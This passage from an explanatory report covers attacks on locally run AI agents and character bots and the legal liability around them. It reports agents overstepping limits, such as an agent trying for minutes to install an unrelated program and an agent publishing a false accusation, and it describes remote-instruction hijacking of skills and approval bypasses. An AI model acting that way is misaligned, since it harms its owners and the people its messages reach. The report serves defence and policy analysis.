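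Scanning is still worth having. It stops known malware, including clumsy copies of old attacks, and makes attackers work harder than they did in January. But a clean result only means that a scanner found nothing. In its audit of one scanner that users can install, ClawHub says the scanner is reasonable to use but warns against treating a "SAFE" result as a guarantee.

### File formats, signatures and records

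Files in some older formats for model weights could run hidden code when a program opened them. Newer formats prevent this by holding only the weights and some descriptive data. They don't protect against anything else in the same download, such as a script the user runs when following the instructions.

HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes an attack of this kind from May. The repository copied the page of a genuine OpenAI model almost word for word but added a loading script that fetched a password stealer. It reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, though HiddenLayer thinks the attackers inflated the figure. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that looked automatically generated. HiddenLayer found almost the same script in six repositories from another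 account. One of them was a quantized "uncensored" model, the kind of model Joel was looking for.

A digital signature identifies a file's publisher but can't show that the publisher is honest. Bitdefender found signs that attackers had taken over established accounts, including one from 2016, and a signature from a hijacked publisher would look valid. The attackers in November's campaign used a genuine, properly signed updating program to load their malicious file. Publishers can also mislead users by taking official-looking names, as Underhill (2026) describes in *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks*.

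Provenance records give users some of a skill's history. Since June, every ClawHub skill has come with a Skill Card that lists its publisher, origin, abilities and scan results, which ClawHub checks itself instead of relying on the publisher's description. A similar record for characters would have helped Joel more than a signature. If Ana had signed her card, his software could have shown him that his copy was not hers, but it would have shown the same for every harmless remix, and he needed to know that someone had removed a line about doctors.

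Signatures would be more useful if the runtime tied the owner's approval to them. Li and colleagues explain that an owner currently approves a skill by name, so a later version inherits the approval even if it does something quite different. A runtime could store a fingerprint of the approved files (a short code that changes whenever they do) and ask the owner again when the fingerprint no longer matches. The drawback is that the owner would be asked after every update, so Li and colleagues suggest asking only when the changes are large.

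Fingerprints don't cover material that a skill fetches from elsewhere. In June, researchers at Air Security published a harmless-looking skill that fetched a web page they controlled. After the skill had passed review, they changed the page and gained control of more than 26,000 agents. None of the scanners they tried had found a problem. Of 142,836 published skills the group examined, 17,822 (about one in eight) relied on outside instructions that someone could change in this way.

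### Sandboxes, permissions and approval

A sandbox restricts a program to the files, networks and other resources its owner allows. Without one, VirusTotal warns, an OpenClaw agent can damage "basically your entire system". A sandbox limits a malicious script even if no scanner has recognised it, but it doesn't stop a program from misusing the resources it is allowed to reach. If Joel's sandbox had given Wren access to his email account, which she needed for her work, she could still have sent his aunt the recipe.

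Permissions decide which tools an agent may use. Hossain and colleagues ran skills in a sandbox and analysed nearly 262,000 lines of logs. They found that confirmed attacks came almost entirely through a few powerful tools, mainly those that run commands, write files, install further skills or start other agents. Hardly any came through tools that only read. An owner can therefore remove much of the risk by leaving out a few tools. For example, a herbalist character that orders seeds doesn't need to run commands.

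Owners tend to grant agents too much access. Bitdefender says that users regularly give OpenClaw access to the whole disk or the command line because this is easier than working out what it needs. A skill's author can list the tools it uses, but the shared standard for skills doesn't require a runtime to enforce the list. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, takes the list into account, but the company's toolkit for building agents ignores it. Someone who chose a skill because it lists few tools might therefore have no protection.

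Installing a skill usually takes a single approval, which covers everything the skill does from then on. In December 2025, researchers at Cato Networks showed that one approval let a skill that claimed to make animated pictures run ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. Li and colleagues propose separate permissions for each kind of action, as on Android phones. But no permission system for agents would have stopped the February campaign completely, because many victims ran the harmful command themselves.

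*ClawdPwned* suggests asking the owner to confirm individual actions. One skill it audited collected full credit card details and made purchases by itself. Confirmation is most valuable for actions that affect other people or can't be undone, such as publishing, paying and sending messages. It would have let MJ Rathbun's operator read the attack on Shambaugh before it went online, and let Joel read Wren's reply before it went out.

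Approval protects owners only if they understand what they are approving. Someone who approves a purchase through the financial adviser's link sees an ordinary order, with no mention of the commission. Frequent requests also train people to click "yes" without reading. It therefore makes sense to ask about only a few actions and show the complete message or payment each time.

### Limits that don't depend on the character's text

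Ana could have written "Never send an email without asking" in Wren's card, and the model would usually have followed it. But Tomas could have deleted the rule, a long conversation could have pushed it out of the model's context, or a skill could have included text saying that an exception applied.

A rule in the runtime, by contrast, doesn't depend on the character's text. Before the runtime carries out the model's request to send an email, it checks the owner's settings. If they allow only drafts, Wren can't send anything, whether her soul file describes a cautious herbalist or a reckless one. The rule also works with a model that no longer refuses requests, so Joel could have run his "uncensored" merge under the same limit.

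Hossain and colleagues recorded a case in which such a limit worked. They installed a skill described as an update checker, which two scanners had already flagged as suspicious, and asked an agent running a Claude model for a routine version check. The agent did not ask about the warnings. It fetched files from the internet and tried to install an unrelated trading program, which failed because the agent lacked administrator rights. It kept trying for another seven minutes. The system had not recognised the skill as malicious, and the researchers say the installation would have succeeded on a machine that grants those rights without a password.

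Such a limit holds only if the agent can't change it. In February 2026 the security company Check Point disclosed flaws in Claude Code that let a downloaded project's settings files run commands before the owner saw any warning. Anthropic has since fixed them. Skills can also write to the files that an agent reads at startup, so a skill's instructions may remain after the owner deletes it. A read-only soul file would keep such instructions out of Wren's character text. Li and colleagues recommend the same protection for configuration files, which would cover her permissions.

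These limits are also crude. A runtime can detect that Wren is trying to email Joel's aunt, but it can't distinguish a birthday greeting from bad medical advice. And the limits stay on the owner's machine when the character is shared. If Joel shared his soul file, the next person would get Wren's personality without Joel's restrictions, and their own software would determine what Wren could do at first.

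### Local classifiers and parental controls

A local content classifier can assess some of what the runtime can't. It is a second model, usually a small one, that runs on the user's own computer and labels messages or replies, for example as encouraging self-harm. Meta and other companies publish such models, and a front end could use one to hold back a reply.

Classifiers have difficulty with character chat. A murderer's threat in a detective story resembles a real one, and users will soon turn off a classifier that interrupts every villain. A classifier that reads one reply at a time also can't detect a user's dependence on a character, and it might miss a dangerous tea recipe that is politely worded. It also needs memory, which is a problem when the main model already fills the graphics card.

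Depending on the system, parental controls can limit which programs a child opens, which websites load and how long the computer stays on, but they generally can't screen what a character says. Website filters also work poorly, because a front end such as SillyTavern opens in the browser as a page from the same computer and won't be on a list of banned sites. A list of permitted programs works better, because a child can't open a front end that isn't on it.

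### Owners who want protection and owners who don't

The owner of a personal computer controls all the tools on it. Like Ana's line about doctors, these tools help owners who want protection, but other owners can switch them off or install software that never had them. A registry can refuse to host a malicious skill, but it can't stop an owner from installing the same files from a folder. Even tamper-resistant weights lose their safeguards if someone with enough time and data retrains them.

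The tools are therefore suited to preventing harms that the owner also wants to avoid. Joel didn't want to lose his passwords or mislead his aunt. But someone who uses an agent to harass a former partner will approve each message. The tools protect the people who receive an agent's messages only as much as its owner chooses. The same is true of people whom a character depicts, because a sandbox doesn't limit whom the character can imitate.

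A child using a parent's computer complicates this, because the owner and the user may want different things. The result depends on whose account the child uses.

| Situation | What the tools can do |
|---|---|
| The child has a limited account, and the parent has chosen which programs it can run | The controls hold unless the child learns the parent's password or finds another device |
| The child uses the parent's account | The child can approve requests and switch tools off, just as the parent could |
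| The child manages their own computer | The tools work only if the child wants them |

In the first situation, the parent can protect a child who doesn't want protection. This is an exception to the claim that local safeguards are only voluntary, and it requires no new features in the character software. But the parent has to set up the account before the child does.

The second situation carries an extra risk if the parent has an agent. A ten-year-old who opens Wren on Joel's computer can reach his email and order supplies with his money, and the child will see any request for approval. Asking for a password before each payment would solve that problem, but it wouldn't affect a conversation that needs no permission.

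Most owners have probably never decided whether they want a sandbox and simply use the developer's defaults. VirusTotal writes that OpenClaw's protections "only help if people actually use them". Joel left in place the default that lets OpenClaw run commands without asking, but nobody had asked him to choose between that and a safer setting.

Default settings can also protect people who never think about security. Ollama, for example, refuses outside connections by default. But the exposed machines in SentinelLABS's scan show that many owners change this setting, probably because it blocks something they want. A strict default with no convenient exception may lead people to remove the protection entirely.

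Developers also have a reason to choose loose defaults. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) argue in *ASTELD* that the features that made OpenClaw accessible to people without technical skills, including its broad system access and open registry, also caused its worst security problems. None of the eight agent platforms they compared both ran on the user's own machine and offered the security a large company would expect.

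A reasonable default would let a personal agent read and draft freely but require it to ask its owner before sending a message, spending money or installing anything. Owners who found this tiresome could exempt particular people or shops while keeping the requirement for the rest. Under this default, Joel could have read Wren's recipe before his aunt received it, though he might still have pressed "send" without reading it.

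## Who is legally responsible for a remixed character

If Joel's aunt had drunk the marsh-root tea instead of seeing a doctor and had become seriously ill, she might have wanted to sue the model's developer, the people who had modified and compressed it, the card's three authors, the hub, the software makers, or Joel himself.

The new laws on AI companions mostly regulate whoever offers a working chatbot to the public, and nobody in this chain did that. The aunt would have to rely on much older law, under which her claim would mainly be against Joel.

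### Who counts as an operator in the United States

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) applies to operators, meaning anyone who offers a "companion chatbot platform" to users in California. Its main duties took effect in January 2026. Such a platform "allows a user to engage with companion chatbots". A companion chatbot is an AI system that gives human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations.

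Operators must tell users that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also have a published procedure for conversations about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users to a crisis line. Anyone injured can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law has no exemption for free or small services, and, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*, it applies wherever the operator is located.

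Character.AI is clearly an operator. Chub AI is also an operator when it sells access to its own chat service, but probably isn't when it only offers a card for download, because a card can't generate replies.

It is harder to say whether SillyTavern counts as a "platform". It contains no model, but it lets people engage with chatbots, so a literal reading of the word could include it. A court might well reject that reading, because an operator must stop a chatbot from talking to users unless the crisis procedure is in place, and SillyTavern's developers can't do that on other people's computers.

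Someone who runs a character alone at home would have to be both the operator and the user, which makes little sense. But if Joel let his friends chat with Wren through his home server, he would fit the definition of an operator, even without charging them.

California has since passed a stricter law for children, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. According to the text on CalMatters (2026), it became law in September 2026, and most of its duties begin in July 2027. It drops the word "platform" and defines an operator as anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to a user in the state. This strengthens the argument for treating someone who distributes a model, a character and the software as one package as an operator, but weakens it for front ends, which supply no chatbot.

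SB 1119 requires an operator to assess the risks to children before offering a new or substantially modified chatbot. The operator must either determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children, which include default limits of one hour per session and two hours a day. It must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, flattering them excessively or trying to treat an illness. A company that hosted Wren for children would therefore need something like Ana's deleted line about doctors.

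Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A volunteer who hosted a free character site used by 200 Californian children and negligently violated one of these duties could face a penalty of up to $1 million. Operators with revenue under $500 million don't need an independent audit until 2032, but the other duties apply to them from the start.

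Twelve states have companion chatbot laws (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, 2026). Three are in force and the other nine take effect in 2027, with Washington's and Oregon's starting on 1 January (Mayer Brown, *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws*, 2026). All twelve require providers to tell users they are talking to an AI and to have a procedure for users who mention suicide or self-harm.

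The laws differ in which chatbots they cover. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, New York's definition refers to remembering the user and starting conversations unprompted, so an OpenClaw agent that keeps memories and works on a schedule fits it better than a SillyTavern card does. Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska have the broadest definition, which covers any conversational AI service that is open to the general public and mainly simulates human conversation (Eichen, in *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you*). A character on a private computer isn't open to the public unless the owner has left the machine exposed by mistake.

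Eichen writes that in all these states, whoever offers the chatbot to the public is responsible for it, whichever model it uses. The developer of an open-weight model is therefore not responsible under these laws for a companion that someone else builds on it.

Connecticut's law would be a particular problem for anyone who hosts a model with its safeguards removed. Tobey and colleagues write that it forbids offering minors a companion if it is reasonably foreseeable that the companion is capable of certain harmful interactions. A host who chose a model because it never refuses would struggle to argue that this capability was unforeseeable. California's governor vetoed a similar bill in 2025, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026).

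### Federal bills

The GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors, is the federal proposal that could affect hobbyists most. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026 (Senator Hawley's office's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026)). The committee replaced the original text, which is still printed in the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), but the original shows how many people a broad definition could cover. It applied to any person who "owns, operates, or otherwise makes available" a chatbot, and a chatbot could be a "software application" as well as an online service.

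The original bill would have required every user to have an account and prove their age, for example with government identification. SillyTavern runs on the user's own machine, so its developers have no company accounts to check. To comply, they would have had to turn it into a different kind of product. Civil liberties groups have called the bill's language overly broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*.

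Other federal bills could override the state laws. In June 2026, two House members proposed overriding state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would also override state laws, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The state companion laws don't cover the developer of Wren's original model, but this duty of care might.

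### Whether a chatbot's output is speech or a product

American law makes it much easier to sue over a defective product than over words. A mother sued Character.AI after her son's death, and the company argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway declined to hold at that early stage that the output was speech. She let product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no appeal ruling that other courts must follow.

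An older case is close to Wren's. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after using a mushroom encyclopedia to decide which mushrooms were safe to eat. The federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states held that the ideas in a book are not a product, and that the publisher had no duty to check them. But the court treated aeronautical charts as products, comparing them to a compass, and suggested that software might be a product too.

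On that reasoning, Ana, Tomas and Ruth are in a strong position, because a card is text. It is easier to argue that the maker of the merged model supplied a product. But strict product liability generally applies to people in the business of supplying them, so it would be hard to use against a hobbyist who gives models away.

The aunt's most realistic claim is therefore against Joel, for negligence. She would have to prove that a careful person wouldn't have let an agent answer personal mail unsupervised, and that she herself would have seen a doctor if Wren hadn't written. She can use the sent message to prove what Wren wrote, but she would need other evidence of what she would have done without it.

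### European and British law

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places most duties on the provider, who develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market, whether or not anyone pays. Supplying a system or model counts as putting it on the market only if it is part of a commercial activity. The Act also excludes deployers (people who use an AI system) whose use is purely personal and non-professional. Joel would fall under that exclusion, even though his agent wrote to someone else.

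Free and open-source systems are mostly exempt too, but people must still be able to tell they are dealing with an AI. Developers of general-purpose open models have less paperwork than other developers, but still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. They lose most of this relief if the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

A person who modifies someone else's model can become its provider. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest a threshold of one-third of the computing that went into training the original. Hobbyists come nowhere near this. A common estimate of training computing is

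*C* = 6 × *N* × *T*

where *N* is the number of weights and *T* the number of tokens. Llama 3 8B, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, took roughly 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold is 2.4 × 10²³. Fine-tuning it on 30 million tokens of role-play takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁸, or less than one part in 160,000 of the threshold. Merging and quantizing involve no training at all.

The threshold depends only on how much training a person did, so someone who trains a model to never refuse a request remains far below it. Under the guidelines, that person has none of a provider's duties for the model, although the change may matter more for safety than one that took much more training.

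Europe's new product liability rules, which apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and anyone who substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. A company that sells access to a model with its safeguards removed could be liable for an injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, while the volunteer who made the model would not be.

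Britain's Online Safety Act, as passed in 2023, applies to card hubs more directly than the American companion laws do. It covers services where users can encounter content that other users have uploaded, including character cards. A hub with enough users in Britain must assess the risk of illegal content and remove any it finds out about, even if the hub is small and free. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The Act doesn't cover a private chat on Joel's computer because no other user can encounter it.

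The offence about AI tools for making child abuse images is in a separate bill, the Crime and Policing Bill introduced in 2025. It covers making, possessing or supplying a tool made or adapted to produce such images, so it could apply to the maker of an image adapter. As introduced, it doesn't cover a text model or a card for a child character in a sexual story. Older law covers some text. The Obscene Publications Act 1959 applies to published obscene writing, and it is a crime to possess a written guide to abusing children.

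The table shows where these rules leave each person in the chain.

| Person | US state companion laws | EU AI Act | UK Online Safety Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | No duties unless it offers a companion itself | Documentation duties, lighter for open models | No duties for publishing weights on someone else's site |
| Modifier or redistributor | No duties unless they host a chatbot | Almost never a provider of the model | The same |
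| Card author | No duties for the text | Probably none | No duties, but the hub may have to remove the card |
| Hub | Probably none for cards; full duties for its own chat service | No provider's duties for carrying other people's files | Must assess risks and remove illegal content |
| Front-end maker | Unclear in California | Mostly exempt if free and open-source | No duties unless users share content through it |
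| User at home | None for private use | None for personal use | None for a private chat |

Each of them can still be sued or prosecuted under the general law if they harm someone.

### When an agent defames someone

If an agent with an edited soul file publishes a false accusation, as Shambaugh says MJ Rathbun did, the agent cannot be sued because it is not a legal person. The obvious defendant is the person running it.

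In the United States, a person suing for defamation must prove that the defendant published a false statement of fact about them and was at fault. Opinions don't count, so a claim over an accusation of gatekeeping is weaker than a claim over an invented event. A private person usually has to prove only that the defendant was careless. Telling an agent to blog often and to reply without asking first would be good evidence of carelessness.

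In the United States, a public figure suing for defamation has to prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. The person running the agent could reply that they never read the post. This gives people a reason not to supervise the agents they run, although the Supreme Court held in 1989 that deliberately avoiding the truth can count against a defendant. A court might treat the maintainer of a widely used program as a public figure in a dispute about that program. In England, the victim would not have to prove fault but would have to show serious harm to their reputation.

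The other people in the chain are much harder to sue:

- **The model's developer.** In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court rejected a radio host's claim over a false accusation that ChatGPT had made about him. The journalist who received it had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and soon found that the accusation was untrue. People who read an agent's blog see no such warning, so a later court could distinguish the case. The victim would still have to find out which model wrote the post, and MJ Rathbun's operator had rotated between several.
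- **The soul file's author.** A line such as "Don't stand down" accuses nobody of anything. A person who shared a file containing it would be liable only in an extreme case, for example if the file told agents to make up crimes about a named person.
- **The website that carried the post.** Section 230, a federal law of 1996, generally protects websites from liability for what others publish on them.

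Identifying the defendant may be the hardest part. The victim can sue an unnamed person and ask a court to order the host to reveal who held the account, but many courts first require evidence for the claim. An operator who used a separate machine and false details may still be untraceable. If the victim finds the operator, the two may disagree about whether the operator ordered the post. This matters less in a negligence case, because an operator who let an unsupervised agent publish may be at fault either way.

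### When someone uses a card to deceive or abuse

Ruth's version of Wren has the name and favourite sayings of her botany teacher. Suppose a swindler downloads it, poses as the teacher and writes to her former pupils asking for money. That is fraud, and using a model to write the messages makes no legal difference. Investigators would start with the bank account and the email provider. Prosecutors wouldn't need the card to convict the swindler, though a copy on the swindler's computer would help show planning.

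Ruth didn't intend any fraud, and helping someone commit fraud is normally a crime only if the helper means to. A pupil who sued her would have to explain why she should have foreseen the fraud. The makers of the model and the front end are further removed from it, because they supplied general tools and knew nothing about the scheme.

The teacher might have her own claim against Ruth for using her name. But in many American states such claims mainly cover commercial uses, and Ruth gave away a piece of fiction. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 requires websites to remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request, but it doesn't apply to text. Section 230 would probably protect the hub, although appeals courts disagree about whether it blocks state claims over the use of a person's name or likeness. In the EU, the teacher could report the card, and the hub could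 become liable if it knew the card was illegal and left it up.

A card can also be the means of abuse. Graphika found characters that play a harsh coach for eating disorders or self-harm, and a fourteen-year-old could download one and run it at home. No operator hosts that conversation, so the child's parents would have no operator to pursue under California's companion laws. In Britain, the Online Safety Act made it a crime to intentionally encourage serious self-harm, even without a particular victim in mind. The offence covers text, so it could apply to the card's author.

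Prosecutors would have to prove that the author meant to encourage self-harm and wasn't writing dark fiction. A description that invites users to let the character push them further would be much better evidence of that intent than the character's cruelty. Prosecutors would also have to find the author, who may have posted under a false name from another country. If several people had edited the character card, only saved versions could show who added the worst lines.

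### Whether hubs and volunteers should have more duties

The best argument for extending duties to hubs is that victims can find them. An anonymous author may be impossible to trace, but a hub has an address, a web host and often a payment company. A hub can also stop further downloads of a card by removing it. The companion laws leave a large gap because they impose duties on a company that hosts conversations with a dangerous character, but probably none on a hub that distributes thousands of copies of it.

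The case for duties on volunteer developers is weaker. The makers of a front end could add a crisis message that users can switch off, but they can't check what happens on other people's machines. Tobey and colleagues report that Colorado's attorney general has proposed judging providers partly on how they test, monitor and document their safeguards. A company can hire people to do this work, but a volunteer might reasonably quit, and the software would lose the person who fixes its security holes.

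Industry has raised similar objections. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports that the American Innovators Network argued SB 1119 would impose disproportionate costs on startups. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) warns that a patchwork of state rules complicates compliance without protecting children much, and favors transparency, parental controls and narrow safeguards. The patchwork is real, since legislators in 37 states introduced nearly 126 chatbot bills in 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*). But these critics are mainly concerned with companies that run chatbots, and parental controls would not help the botany teacher.

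California has already had to consider how another law should treat volunteers. Its Digital Age Assurance Act, due to take effect in January 2027, requires operating systems to pass on a signal of the user's age. Linux developers and the digital rights group EFF objected, so legislators wrote an amendment, AB 1856. It exempts anyone who distributes an operating system or application under terms that let people copy, share and modify it (Linuxiac's *California’s Age Verification Bill Passes with Linux Exemption Intact*). Both chambers passed the amendment in August 2026 with no votes against, CyberInsider (2026) reports, and EFF dropped its opposition to the amendment but still opposes the Act.

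A companion law could copy that exemption to protect SillyTavern's developers. But if the law also exempted models, it would protect anyone who used the Apache 2.0 license to publish a model with its safeguards removed, including a company that did so to attract paying customers. Exempting only non-commercial work, as Europe's product liability rules do, would avoid this but would leave out large free hubs.

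Strict rules can also make a hub leave a country. In July 2025 Civitai blocked visitors from Britain, citing the burden of the Online Safety Act. The block kept casual British users away from a site with a lot of sexual content, but it didn't make Civitai safer for anyone else, and British users could still reach the site by disguising their location. Hubs and authors in countries that won't enforce British or Californian judgments have even less reason to comply.

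A duty to act on reports is easier to justify than a duty to check everything in advance, because hubs can already remove cards and the work grows with the number of complaints. Reporting should not require an account, since people depicted in cards often have no other connection to the site. The botany teacher would then have a way to get her name taken off Ruth's card if a former pupil told her it was there.
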